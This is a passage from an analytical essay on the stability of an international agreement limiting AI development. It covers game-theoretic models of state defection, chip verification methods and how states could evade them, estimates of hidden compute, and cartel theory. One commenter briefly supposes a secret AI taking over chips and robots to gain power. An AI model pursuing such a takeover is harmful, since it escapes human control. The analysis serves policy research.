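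Nuclear proliferation is a parallel case. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) models a contest between AI tools that help states build a bomb and tools that help others catch them. If detection lags far behind, two or three more states may start secret programmes. In the paper's middle scenario, a crash effort to improve detection cuts cumulative ten-year risk by about 64 per cent. But when the tools that help proliferators improve very fast, export controls and restrictions on AI models help more than better detectors. Detection might similarly fall behind during an intelligence explosion, when T would be falling fastest.

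An agreement that leaves AI capacity in place and relies on verification makes it easy to defect suddenly, but Aarne and Petrie think it may also give the first defector a smaller advantage. Honest members that still have working data centres can rejoin the race within days, which they could not do if they had dismantled them.

Fear of catastrophe might also grow. If governments raised their estimate of p from 0.1 to 0.3 as AI approached the decisive level, the danger period in the illustration would shrink from 7.3 months to one month, and it would disappear if their estimate reached one-third. But fear restrains only the governments that are afraid, and Shulman and Armstrong expected the powers most optimistic about the risks to be more likely to take the lead.

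Fear of catastrophe can also make cheating safer by discouraging retaliation. In Gan's model, states deter a breakout by threatening to restart their own development. When a race carries an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe, a leader that catches its rival cheating would rather stay paused than add to the danger by racing too. The rival knows this, so no amount of monitoring deters it. The threat becomes believable only after about six months of safety research have made a race less likely to end in catastrophe.

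Members may not know how close they are to the decisive level. In Stafford and Trager's model, each discovery has the same chance of being the breakthrough (10 per cent in the main example), however many have come before. The expected number of discoveries still needed therefore never falls, and if the gap between the two states stays the same, neither has more reason to cheat late in the agreement than early. Roussel and colleagues suggest that knowing which capability is needed might encourage a confident front-runner to race, whereas uncertainty leaves neither side sure of winning.

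Real governments would probably revise their estimates of how close the breakthrough was as AI progressed. If they saw AI systems take over most AI research, they might decide that it was months away, and the temptation to cheat would then jump instead of rising gradually. This would happen even if they were wrong, because a government decides whether to cheat based on how close it believes the breakthrough is.

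The payoff from cheating therefore does not have to rise steadily. Suppose that a serious accident raises p from 0.1 to 0.3 when a cheater needs three more months. Cheating is worth 1.05 with six months left, 0.91 with three and 1.00 with one. An agreement could go through a dangerous period, become safer, and then come under pressure again.

For the payoff to keep rising, T has to fall faster than detection improves. Governments also have to recognise that they are getting close and keep expecting a lead to last. Their fear of a race must not grow enough to cancel the better odds. The agreement must not become much more valuable either. The model fixes its value at 1, but permitted AI could bring growing benefits that cheating would put at risk. If the agreement became 30 per cent more valuable, keeping it would be the better choice even with one month of work left. All these conditions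 could hold at once in a fast intelligence explosion that governments saw coming and did not much fear.

### Leader or laggard

Unequal members face different temptations. In Stafford and Trager's main model, each state can see what the other is doing, and the leader shares one older discovery each time it makes a new one. The laggard can break the bargain by doing its own research, and the leader can break it by refusing to share. Either breach starts a race. The first state to make the breakthrough benefits in every later period, while the other suffers a continuing loss.

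In the draft's main example, the laggard breaks the bargain if it is one discovery behind, because it has a fair chance of overtaking the leader. At a gap of two, both states keep the bargain. At three or more, the leader breaks it because the laggard no longer poses enough of a threat to justify sharing. When Stafford and Trager reduce the penalty for losing from 4 to 1, the laggard would accept the bargain at any gap, but the leader always refuses to share. Higher stakes can therefore make an agreement possible by giving a leader more reason to fear a race. But Stafford and Trager establish this pattern under conditions that include a low chance that any given discovery is decisive, so it may not hold once states think the breakthrough is near.

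Under this bargain, unlike in a negotiated AI monopoly, the leader makes the breakthrough alone and the laggard gives up any hope of making it first. A shared ceiling would require much more of the leader.

In Gan's model, both states pause under an agreement that preserves each side's expected share of control. If the leader expects a race to give it 55 per cent of control instead of 50, the follower gains less from cooperating and has more reason to cheat. The longest sustainable pause then drops from 18.9 months to 10.8.

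A weak follower might still gain little from cheating. In Gan's main example, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the paused leader, but its own research runs at only 13 per cent of the leader's pace at the same level of capability. Even if the leader stays paused for the full 36 months, it still reaches the final level of capability first. This follower would benefit from cheating only if it could use its temporary lead, such as by coercing the leader before the pause ended. A follower with as much compute as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and would be a much more serious threat.

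Hostility also affects the laggard's choice. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a 2022 paper by Stafford, Trager and Allan Dafoe, finds that a laggard close behind a very hostile leader will cut corners on safety to gamble for an advantage. If the leader is less hostile, the laggard avoids risky technology unless it catches up.

A little experimental evidence suggests that people take more risks when they fall behind. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired 338 participants in a game where each repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. An unsafe choice moved a player forward 1.5 steps instead of one and gave a larger immediate payoff, but it raised the risk of a setback if the player won or tied. Players who were behind chose the unsafe option more often than players who were ahead, and players were also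 more likely to choose it after their opponent had. The effect of position came from an exploratory analysis and was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions. Players had no treaty to break and could not hide their moves, so the experiment is better evidence about a laggard's willingness to take risks than about secret defection.

Whether the leader or the laggard is more tempted depends largely on what the agreement gives each of them. An agreement that locks in the leader's advantage leaves the laggard with little to lose by cheating. A common ceiling on capability could equalize the members' AI systems, but the state with more chips and researchers could still finish a covert project sooner, and so would have to hide it for less time.

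## How well a secret AI project could hide

Whether a member gains by defecting secretly depends on how long a covert project takes and how likely the other members are to find it. The illustration above used an invented detection rate of 10 per cent a month. Researchers have estimated how much compute a state could hide, how quickly it could progress with that compute, and what inspectors might notice.

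### What inspectors would look at

Training frontier AI takes thousands of specialised chips running for months, so most verification plans focus on the chips. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), inspectors have to confirm that members use their declared compute as they say they do, and that there is no undeclared use, either in a known data centre or at a hidden site. The paper describes six largely independent layers of verification that could do this.

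| Layer | What it would reveal | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features built into chips | Records of what each chip has done | Suppliers may be untrustworthy, and insecure chips may need replacing |
| Taps on the network between chips | Data that does not match the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Sensors, such as power meters | Whether declared work accounts for all the compute used | Checking the results probably requires separate computers that both sides trust |
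| Whistleblower programmes | Violations that staff know about | Success depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistent accounts | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Evidence from spies, intercepted signals and hacking | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

Baker and colleagues think that a full version of any one verification layer could be enough to police an agreement by itself, and they found a plausible answer to every technical problem they identified. For now, though, a state could probably get around the chip features, taps and sensors. Whistleblower programmes, interviews and spying need much less preparation, but nobody knows how well they would work. They might also fail together, since staff too loyal to report a violation would probably lie about it in interviews.

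Power meters on declared chips cannot detect undeclared ones. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), a survey for MIRI, recommends tracking chips from the factory onwards instead of relying on a search for secret data centres. Such data centres may be hard to detect, and training one model across several sites is becoming easier. The supply chain for chips is much narrower. One company, TSMC, makes about 90 per cent of the world's most advanced AI chips, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025).

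Inspectors could start immediately by counting the chips in declared data centres and installing cameras to make sure none leave. They could then audit how the owners use the chips. In the approach Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting, a data centre keeps a register of its work and inspectors check the entries, for example by rerunning some of the work on a trusted computer. The owner then has to show that the remaining chip-hours are too few for a forbidden training run.

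Inspectors could also check the register by measuring power use. Scher and Thiergart expected this to be difficult against a state that was trying to cheat, though easier if inspectors could see the code for a while. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) tested the idea by comparing the current a chip draws with a reference recording of the declared work. In the laboratory, the detection rate was high when the reference was complete. The method is limited when the reference is incomplete or corrupt, which would matter a great deal if inspectors had to get the reference from the state they were inspecting.

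Most of these tools are not ready. In the December 2026 LessWrong post *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, David (in Somerville) expects a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would allow the data centres to reopen. Scher and Thiergart also think most of the mechanisms need years of research, but that physical access can often substitute for them. An agreement signed soon might therefore be verifiable only if members accepted very intrusive inspections or gave up much of their ordinary AI.

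### How much compute a state could hide

The most detailed estimate comes from the AI Futures Project, in a supplement to Plan A. The project estimates that China could obtain between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI compute (an 80 per cent interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation, if China starts diverting chips a year before the deal and does so competently, and the United States carries out the plan competently. The United States might have strong suspicions long before it had unambiguous evidence.

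The scenario has about 200 million H100e worldwide at the start of 2029. For that total, the range is 200,000 to 2.8 million H100e. In the branch where China attempts a covert project, the project has about 500,000 H100e, or 0.25 per cent of the total.

A commenter on the plan cited a much higher figure, a median of 1.5 million H100e, or 0.75 per cent of the same total. Both figures fall within the project's range. One of the plan's authors replied that the median estimates how much China might manage to divert and does not yet account for detection, whereas the authors chose 500,000 for one version of the story.

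Chip smuggling provides some real-world evidence. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e entered China through 2025 in violation of American export controls, with a median of 660,000, about a third of all the compute in China. A hidden stock of 500,000 H100e is therefore quite plausible in size. But smugglers only had to get the chips into China, and nobody then had to hide them from international inspectors for years.

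Epoch AI's estimate of how many chips China owns also has a range 1.3 million H100e wide. If inspectors started with the same uncertainty, they could overlook a stock more than twice as large as the one in the scenario. An accurate count at the start of an agreement may therefore matter as much as good monitoring afterwards.

Auditing declared data centres also leaves some room for error. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026), who also co-wrote Plan A, propose that AI companies log all their compute use so that auditors can verify a slowdown. They argue that a basic version would not withstand companies' efforts to cheat, but that extra measures could limit the error to about 6 per cent. If a country had 20 million H100e and the same error applied to its whole stock, the auditors could be wrong by 1.2 million, again more than twice the size of the scenario's covert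 project.

### How long the project would take

A covert project with so little compute would be slow, taking more than a decade in the scenario to reach an intelligence explosion. One reader was baffled that it would take so long, because an unrestricted race would have produced superintelligence in 2031, only about a year after the deal takes full effect in early 2030.

One reply is that compute is a key driver of progress. AI research would be using about half of the world's 200 million H100-equivalents, 200 times as much compute as the covert project would have.

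A crude rule gives a similar result to the project's own, more detailed model. Suppose research speed rises with the square root of compute. A project with 1/200 of the compute is then about 14 times slower, so a year's work takes about 14 years. The table applies this rule to the range of estimates. Its last column gives the yearly chance of detection that would leave the project a 10 per cent chance of finishing undetected.

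| Share of world compute | H100e | Years needed for one year's work | Yearly chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 200,000 | 22 | 10% |
| 0.25% | 500,000 | 14 | 15% |
| 0.75% | 1.5 million | 8 | 25% |
| 1.4% | 2.8 million | 6 | 32% |

If the project takes 14 years, inspectors do not have to be very good. Three independent sources of information, each with a 5 per cent chance of exposing the project in a given year, would together have a 14 per cent chance of exposing it that year. Chip failures could be another obstacle. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement thought that most chips would break after about five years of use, which would badly hurt a project that could not replace them. All the projects in the table take longer than five years.

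The AI Futures Project puts the chance of success in this scenario below 10 per cent, because the covert project has to both stay hidden and progress fast enough. It concludes that the attempt would not be worthwhile. By 2040 the governments in the story are very confident that no covert project exists, largely because of better lie detectors and ways of monitoring AI without exposing private data. One author thought the governments would probably have found a project of this size even without those technologies, but was less sure.

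Aarne and Petrie's stability condition supports the conclusion for a fairly contented government. In the earlier illustration, a secret project with about a 10 per cent chance of finishing undetected was not worth starting, and V would have to be slightly above 2 to make it worthwhile. A government that badly wanted to dominate its rivals might therefore start one even with poor odds of finishing undetected.

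One reader objected that China would win whatever happened to its covert project, because the deal would slow the United States down. But China would also get that benefit if it kept the deal, so it is mainly a reason to sign. Cheating would give China the chance to make progress while the Americans hold back. Even a project that never reached decisive capability might narrow the American lead before the deal ended, and the estimate of less than 10 per cent does not count such partial gains. A comment in the same discussion suggested seeing the plan as a trade, in which the United States gives up some of its lead for several years of safety research, expecting China to cheat a little and eventually leave.

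All these estimates are uncertain. The day after Plan A was published, Larsen (2026) wrote in *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* that members of the Plan A team had different intuitions about covert projects and were still substantially uncertain. He thought more research could greatly improve the analysis.

### Why the starting date matters

The 14-year figure assumes that a year of full-speed work remains when the deal begins. If only three months remain, the same project needs about three and a half years. If one month remains, it needs 14 months, so inspectors would have to be far better at finding it. If the deal starts late, the covert project also has more capable AI to do its research, and the square-root rule doesn't include this effect.

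One of Plan A's authors said covert projects would be much more worrying if the deal started deep into an intelligence explosion, such as when AI can already do all the coding at a leading AI company. In Plan A's scenario, the deal starts about a year before that point. The author thought things looked very good with that start and would look even better with an earlier one.

But governments may not be willing to act that early. The same author expected political support to grow as AI had larger effects on the world. Governments could therefore be most likely to agree when covert projects are hardest to stop.

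Plan A's starting date already looks late by the current forecasts of several of its authors. *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, a November 2026 report by a group that includes them, responded to new estimates from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, who wrote the update, now expect that, without a deliberate slowdown, AI will probably be able to replace all the human researchers at an AI company in 2027. They also see a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

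If Lifland and colleagues are right, a deal signed in 2029 would begin well into the intelligence explosion, and the estimates of a decade or more and a success rate below 10 per cent would no longer apply. They also think China could probably steal the method for training this kind of AI researcher, and might steal the model itself. A covert project could then start close to the frontier. Lifland and colleagues want companies to pause first and governments to agree a deal afterwards.

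### Leaked algorithms

Better algorithms could make a small stock of chips much more useful. Plan A requires companies to publish their AI research, so a covert project could read nearly all of it. If new methods let each chip do the work of ten, the scenario's 500,000 H100e would be equivalent to 5 million, and the square-root rule would reduce the 14 years to about four and a half. Efficiency would improve that much in just over two years at the threefold yearly gain that Scher and colleagues use.

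Plan A acknowledges that algorithms are hard to contain. It therefore proposes heavily limiting algorithmic progress and letting AI advance mainly through more compute, which a covert project cannot copy. Where better methods are unavoidable, it recommends that regulators favour ones that do not spread easily, such as huge collections of training tasks or software designed together with particular hardware. It also predicts that companies will invest less in algorithms if competitors can use the results for free.

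That last incentive may be weak. One commenter said that Romeo Dean, who co-wrote the plan, conceded on a podcast that slowing algorithmic progress would depend mostly on regulation. Another commenter doubted that regulators could slow it more than twofold. He imagined an Indian company publishing too little about a new technique, and foreign companies copying it before an understaffed American agency could get a decision from the president. He was more confident that governments could control chips and factories, because these are physical objects.

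One reader considered the more extreme possibility that somebody finds an algorithm as efficient as the human brain. If a brain performs about 10^15 operations per second (one petaFLOP per second), a covert project with 1.5 million H100e could then do the work of at least 1.5 million brains, which would be more than enough compute for superintelligence. Estimates of the brain's computing power vary by several orders of magnitude, and nobody knows how to write such an algorithm. But the example shows that a compute limit prevents superintelligence only while algorithms remain inefficient.

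Some critics of Plan A would rather dismantle the chip supply chain. The AI Futures Project replied that a covert project with 100,000 chips would gain little in a world that already had abundant compute and advanced AI, but might gain a lot in a world that had stopped building them. After ten years of secret work, such a project could have algorithms ten or a hundred times better and be only a few years from automating AI research. The commenter who proposed dismantling the supply chain guessed that espionage would have a better than 70 per cent chance of exposing the project. He also thought that a secret AI would struggle to turn its intelligence into power if there were no chips and robots for it to take over. Neither side had data to settle the question, and the AI Futures Project said it was not obvious which plan was safer.

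### What rivals can see

Even an observer who knew exactly what chips a rival had could not tell from them how close the rival was to superintelligence. In the AI Frontiers essay on superintelligence deterrence, Arnold argues that chips, compute and data centres may be poor indicators of progress, because new algorithms, architectures or ways of using data can matter just as much. DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025, surprised senior American policymakers with how much the Chinese company had achieved at relatively low cost.

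Arnold gives three further reasons for doubt. A breakthrough could happen faster than intelligence agencies can recognise it. Research may be spread over many laboratories and sites, which makes it harder to follow. Spying can itself cause a crisis, partly because an agency that monitors a rival's research can also steal it.

Arnold writes about rivals who watch each other mainly through espionage and prepare to sabotage any project that gets too far ahead. An agreement with inspections would give them much better information about declared chips, and it could slow progress enough for intelligence agencies to keep up. But a small covert project is most dangerous when it has a new algorithm and works at a site inspectors don't know about, and they would still have trouble spotting that.

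Poor information can also cause false alarms. In Arnold's example, the United States sees China stockpiling advanced chips and concludes that China is racing ahead, when it is preparing a national cloud computing service. Under an agreement, the same mistake could make an honest member suspicious enough that starting its own covert project becomes the better choice.

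## Cartel stability theory

Firms that fix prices also depend on rivals who would gain by cheating. A *cartel* is a group of firms that agree to compete less, usually by all charging the same high price. Any member can win customers from the others by secretly charging a little less. Courts will not enforce the agreement, and most countries now ban it, so a cartel lasts only while its members find it worth keeping. Economists have worked out when members should find it worth keeping, and their theory can be compared with the records of hundreds of real cartels.

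### Why a cartel can last

Suppose two firms make the same product for $6 a unit. Each week, 100 customers buy one unit apiece from the cheaper firm, and will pay up to $10. If the firms compete, they undercut each other until the price falls to $6 and neither makes a profit. As a cartel, they charge $10, share the customers and earn $200 each. A member that drops its price to $9.99 gets all the customers and earns $399.

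If the firms did business for only one week, each would cheat. *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames* (Friedman, 1971) gives the standard account of why they might not if they expect to keep doing business. Each firm charges the cartel price as long as all the others have done so. Once any firm cheats, all of them return to competing permanently. The firm that cheated gains once, then loses its cartel profit in every later week.

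How much that loss matters depends on the *discount factor*, δ, which is the value today of a dollar due one period from now. At δ = 0.9, next week's dollar is worth 90 cents. Let D be a firm's profit in a period when it cheats, C its profit in the cartel and N its profit under normal competition. Keeping the agreement is worth

C + δC + δ²C + … = C/(1 − δ),

and cheating is worth D now and N in every later period, or D + δN/(1 − δ). The cartel therefore holds if

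δ ≥ (D − C)/(D − N).

In the example, rounding the cheat's profit up to $400 gives a threshold of (400 − 200)/(400 − 0), or 0.5. At δ = 0.9, the agreement is worth $2,000 to each firm, compared with $400 for cheating.

A cartel is harder to sustain with more members, because each has a smaller share to lose and more customers to take from the others. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003) shows that the minimum discount factor needed to sustain collusion among n identical firms is 1 − 1/n, which is 0.67 for three firms and 0.9 for ten. But in one sample of American cases, 64 per cent of the cartels with more than ten members lasted at least six years, compared with 52 per cent of the smaller ones. *What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006), a survey of research on cartels, notes that large cartels usually had a trade association to organise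 them.

The idea that patience matters has better support. *Price-Fixing Hits Home* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2015) studied more than 500 cartels that the US Department of Justice prosecuted between 1961 and 2013. Cartels were more likely to break up when real interest rates were high, which makes future profits worth less.

### Cheating that goes unseen

The basic condition assumes that everybody notices cheating after one period. If a cheat stays hidden for k periods, it earns D in each of them. Suppose that profits then fall to zero, as in the example. Cheating is worth 400(1 − δ^k)/(1 − δ), keeping the agreement is worth 200/(1 − δ), and the cartel holds if

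δ^k ≥ 1/2.

At a discount factor of δ = 0.9, a cartel survives a six-period delay in detecting cheating, but not a seven-period delay. Cheating for six periods is worth $1,874 and cheating for seven is worth $2,087, compared with $2,000 for keeping the agreement.

| Discount factor per period | Longest delay the cartel survives |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1 period |
| 0.80 | 3 periods |
| 0.90 | 6 periods |
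| 0.95 | 13 periods |
| 0.99 | 68 periods |

Ivaldi and colleagues derive the same condition for firms that can change their prices only at set intervals, so a slow response helps a cheating firm as much as slow detection does.

At ordinary interest rates these delays are long. If firms discount the future by 10 per cent a year, a two-firm cartel could survive cheating that went undetected for seven years. With ten firms the condition becomes δ^k ≥ 0.9, and the limit falls to about 13 months. But a firm that lost all its customers would notice long before seven years had passed, so a cheat that wants to stay hidden can take only a few. Its gain depends on how many it can take before the others become suspicious.

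### Secret price cuts

Stigler (1964), in *A Theory of Oligopoly*, made secret price cutting the central question about cartels. Firms rarely see what their rivals' customers pay, and a seller can disguise a discount by changing some other term of the deal. Suppose that a rival has a 1 per cent chance of noticing each discount. The chance that it notices at least one of n discounts is 1 − 0.99^n, which is 63 per cent for 100 discounts and 99.996 per cent for 1,000. A cheating firm would therefore offer secret discounts to a few large customers, and Stigler expected cartels to maintain their prices for small shops even while cutting them for big chains.

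If secret discounts stay hidden, rivals have to infer cheating from the customers they lose. Some customers change suppliers anyway, so a firm can't treat every loss as proof. Stigler calculated how much a cheating firm could gain if each rival became suspicious only when its losses were more than one standard deviation above normal. Suppose there are two sellers and 95 per cent of customers usually return to the same one. With 20 customers, the cheating firm can increase its sales by 6.9 per cent before its rival suspects anything. With 100 it can gain 3.1 per cent, and with 400 only 1.5 per cent, because chance losses average out.

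The temptation to cheat grows with the number of sellers. With 100 customers and ten sellers, a cheat can take 4.2 per cent of its normal sales from each of nine rivals, or about 38 per cent in all, without giving any one of them good reason to suspect it. The one-standard-deviation rule is arbitrary, and a cartel with a lower threshold for suspicion would catch cheats sooner but make more false accusations.

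Stigler argued that governments strengthen cartels among their suppliers when they open sealed bids in public, because every member can see who undercut the agreed price. He expected collusion to be weak in construction, where most projects are one-offs and a firm that loses a contract has no past pattern to compare it with. He thought fixing each member's share of the market was probably the best protection against cheating, because a firm that cannot keep extra sales has no reason to cut its price. Inspectors then need to check only how much each firm sells, which is usually easier to find out than what it charges.

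### Cheating or bad luck

*Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly* (2010) uses a dice game to show how evidence of cheating builds up. A player expects to lose 15 rounds in 50 but loses 20. With a fair die, a player would lose at least 20 about 8 per cent of the time. The chance of losing at least 40 in 100 is about 2 per cent, and the chance of losing at least 400 in 1,000 is less than one in a billion. A player who waits for more evidence will eventually be nearly certain of cheating, but may lose a lot of money first.

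In 1984 Edward Green and Robert Porter asked what a cartel should do when it can't wait to be certain that a member has cheated. Ivaldi and colleagues explain a simplified version of their model by the economist Jean Tirole. Each of two firms sees only its own sales, and in some periods nobody buys anything. A firm that sells nothing doesn't know whether demand has vanished or its rival has undercut it. If it always assumed that demand had vanished, the rival could undercut it every week and blame the lack of demand.

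The two firms do best if they start a price war whenever one of them sells nothing, charge $6 for a fixed number of periods, and then return to $10. The war should last just long enough to make cheating unprofitable on average, since a longer one gives up profit unnecessarily. The table shows the model's results for the two-firm example, with δ = 0.9.

| Chance of no demand in a period | Shortest price war that deters cheating | Profit lost to price wars |
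|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 periods | 15% |
| 20% | 2 periods | 25% |
| 30% | 4 periods | 48% |
| 40% | 8 periods | 67% |

Neither firm ever cheats in this model, and both know it. They still start a price war after a bad week, because if a firm didn't respond, its rival would have a reason to cheat the next week. If demand vanishes more than about 44 per cent of the time, even the threat of a permanent price war cannot hold the cartel together.

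Stigler took price wars as a sign that secret cheating had destroyed a cartel, but in Green and Porter's model they deter members from cheating. Levenstein and Suslow find that successful cartels seldom collapse over cheating or punish it with price wars. Members of an American sugar cartel usually ignored violations or matched them, and bromine producers negotiated payments from the offender. Cartels preferred to get better information about what their members were doing. The firms that fixed the price of citric acid in the 1990s exchanged monthly sales figures, and a company that exceeded its quota had to buy citric acid the next year from one that had fallen short.

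*Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2010) examined 81 international cartels that American or European authorities convicted after 1990. About a third had a plan to compensate members whose sales fell short, and these were significantly less likely to break up. Cartels that retaliated against suspected cheats were significantly more likely to collapse without intervention by the authorities. Retaliation may not have caused all of those collapses, since a cartel that is already failing has more cheating to punish.

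### Booms

So far the gain from cheating has been the same in every period. In 1986 Julio Rotemberg and Garth Saloner considered what happens if demand goes up and down unpredictably. Cheating is then most tempting in a boom, because the cheat steals an unusually large market and is punished later, when demand will probably be back to average.

Suppose that each week brings either 150 customers or 50, with equal probability. The average is still 100, but Ivaldi and colleagues' formula puts the threshold at 0.6 instead of 0.5. If δ is 0.55, the cartel would be safe with steady demand, but in a busy week at $10, a firm gains an extra $300 by cheating and risks future profits worth only $244.

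The cartel can survive busy weeks by giving up some profit and lowering its price until cheating stops paying, which here happens at about $8.10. Each firm then earns about $157 a week. A firm that cheated would gain about another $157, but it would risk future profits worth about the same amount. In quiet weeks the members go back to $10, because there are too few customers for cheating to be worth the risk.

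The evidence for the theory that booms strain cartels is mixed. A study of German cartels before the First World War found that recessions did little harm, but that the more successful firms grew tired of the restrictions when prosperity returned. In the American highway industry, average bids fell when employment rose, which also fits the theory. But in case studies of 19 industries, Levenstein and Suslow found that business cycles hardly seemed to matter in most of them. They argue that a cartel was probably fragile to begin with if ordinary, visible ups and downs could destroy it.

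### Expected decline

In Rotemberg and Saloner's model, a boom doesn't help firms predict future demand. John Haltiwanger and Joseph Harrington noted in 1991 that demand usually moves in cycles, so firms can often see a slump coming. Collusion is then hardest to sustain just after the peak, when a firm can still gain a lot by undercutting the others but the future profits it would put at risk are shrinking. If 150-customer and 50-customer weeks alternate, the threshold rises from 0.60 to 0.63. At the same level of demand, collusion is easier when demand is still rising, because the members expect larger future profits.

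A steady decline in demand destabilises a cartel more than cyclical demand does. If demand shrinks by a fraction s each period, two firms need a discount factor of at least 1/(2(1 − s)) to sustain collusion, which is 0.56 for a decline of 10 per cent and 0.71 for 30 per cent. If demand halves every period, they cannot sustain collusion however patient they are.

Ivaldi and colleagues get the same formula when s is the chance in each period that a drastic innovation drives existing firms out of the market. Firms that expect to lose their market soon have little to fear from a price war, so they are more tempted to cheat now. The formula holds whether an outsider or a cartel member makes the breakthrough, as long as cheating on price does not affect who makes it. A covert AI project would break that condition.

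A definite end date makes a cartel even less stable. If both firms know which week will be the last, both will cheat in that week because neither can be punished afterward. Since they will both cheat in the last week anyway, they have no reason to hold back in the week before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier week. The basic condition therefore requires that there is always some chance of another period.

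Real cartels show some of this pattern. A study of American export cartels found them more likely to end in downturns that firms could anticipate, while unexpected swings made no difference. In the sample of 81 international cartels, Levenstein and Suslow found that general interest rates had no apparent effect on stable cartels, but that members close to bankruptcy were too impatient to keep colluding. A firm that may not exist next year has little reason to give up a sale today, and its rivals may prefer to push it out of business.

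### Large, infrequent orders

A single very large order has the same effect as a boom. Suppose a new customer offers the two firms in the example a one-off order for 1,000 units. If they share it at $10, each earns $2,000. A firm that undercuts the other earns $4,000, a gain of $2,000, but loses future profits worth only $1,800 at δ = 0.9. Any order above 900 units, or nine ordinary weeks of sales, would break the agreement at the full price.

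*A dynamic theory of countervailing power* (Snyder, 1996) describes how five American producers of the antibiotic tetracycline responded to an unusually large order in 1956. They had settled into submitting identical bids of $19.1884 a bottle to the Veterans Administration, whose largest order was for 30,000 bottles. In October, the military's medical purchasing agency asked for 94,000. Two firms kept to the old price, but Bristol-Myers bid $18.97 and Lederle bid $11.00.

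Snyder shows that a buyer can create its own boom by saving up orders. The threat of doing so may be enough. If the sellers know that the buyer could wait and then place one big order, they have to keep their regular price low enough that waiting isn't worthwhile. The less the buyer loses by waiting, the lower the price the sellers can sustain. Ivaldi and colleagues mention that the US government bought vaccines in bulk for this reason. Bulk buying also leaves longer gaps between contracts, which delays retaliation against a seller that cheats.

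Large orders are also harder to share fairly. In the 1950s, American makers of electrical equipment took turns winning switchgear contracts under a formula based on the phases of the moon. That worked because the orders were small and frequent. A single order for a turbine generator could equal a year's sales, and no firm would happily wait for its next turn, so the conspirators had to meet to negotiate each one.

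Large customers do not reliably destroy cartels. American export cartels that sold to relatively large buyers dissolved sooner, but the citric acid and vitamin cartels of the 1990s sold to companies such as Coca-Cola, Procter & Gamble and Kellogg. Only one investigation that Levenstein and Suslow know of began with a complaint from a big customer, a steel firm that bought graphite electrodes. Some cartels charged their largest customers less, roughly in line with the theory, and a large firm may not mind being overcharged if its smaller competitors are overcharged more.

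### How long cartels last and why they end

The most common estimates of a cartel's average life are between five and eight years, and *Cartel Detection and Duration Worldwide* describes that as a rule of thumb that has barely changed in a century. In Levenstein and Suslow's survey, though, many cartels collapsed within a year, many others lasted five to ten years, and a few lasted for decades. The De Beers diamond cartel went a hundred years before its first breakdown.

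The table compares their later study of convicted cartels with the samples in their survey that record why cartels failed. The first four rows combine cheating with disagreements among members, such as quarrels over market shares, so they give an upper limit for cheating alone.

| Sample | Cartels | Average life in years | Share that ended through cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| International, 1819–1964, fuller records | 23 | 3.8 | up to 43% |
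| International, 1819–1964, thinner records | 29 | 4.6 | up to 59% |
| International, 1888–1984 | 54 | 7.3 | up to 33% |
| International, 1920–1939 | 71 | 3.7, or 8.3 counting those the Second World War cut short | up to 24% |
| Case studies of 19 industries | 50 | 14 (median 6) | 6% |
| International, convicted after 1990 | 81 | 8.1 (median 7) | 8% of the 79 with a known cause |

The case studies best separate cheating from other causes of cartel breakdown. Only three of the 50 cartels ended because of cheating. New competitors ended just over a third, failure to agree on terms about a quarter, war 15 per cent, and legal action slightly more than 10 per cent.

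These figures understate the problem of cheating because they count only the cases where prevention failed, and cartels put a great deal of effort into prevention. Many of the 81 convicted cartels tolerated some cheating for as long as they lasted. Cartels did much worse when their agreements were too hard to police. A railway cartel in the American Midwest broke down repeatedly in the nineteenth century. Its periods of cooperation lasted less than two years on average, and one historian of the industry blamed its failure on the impossibility of stopping members from cheating.

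The figure for the convicted cartels also leaves out defection by members who informed on their cartel. Almost 80 per cent of these cartels ended when the authorities intervened, but the authorities learned of some from a member who reported the cartel in return for immunity. Shell informed on a wax cartel in March 2005, a month after the members had failed to agree on prices. The drug company Rhône-Poulenc, already in trouble over vitamins, confessed to an unprofitable cartel in methionine, an animal-feed additive, but did not report a profitable one in another chemical. Both firms seem to have left when the agreement was no longer worth keeping, as the theory predicts, though the records list the cause as legal action.

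The cartels that economists can study may not be typical. Very short-lived cartels often disappear before anyone notices them, which makes the average life look too long, though the best-hidden ones may never be discovered, which could bias the average the other way. Stigler suspected that the older literature exaggerated the role of secret price cuts, because conspiracies that control them are less likely to be discovered. Scholars also tend to write case studies of industries with a long or eventful history and good archives.

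Tougher enforcement can also distort the figures. It may cause the weakest cartels to collapse at once, so that the ones investigators catch over the next few years are unusually durable. The dates are uncertain too; for example, members of a cartel in organic peroxides, which are industrial chemicals, disagreed about whether it had ended around 1992 and been replaced by another or had just gone through a difficult period.

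## Cheating when success ends the competition

A cartel can last for years because a member that cheats still has to deal with the others afterwards. But a state that broke an AI agreement and reached decisive capability might leave nobody able to punish it. The table compares the two kinds of agreement.

| | Price-fixing cartel | Negotiated AI monopoly |
|---|---|---|
| What a cheat gains | Extra sales until the others respond | A chance of lasting dominance |
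| How the others notice | They lose customers | They have to search for a covert project |
| What follows | A price war or a demand for compensation | A race or sanctions if the cheat fails, perhaps nothing if it succeeds |
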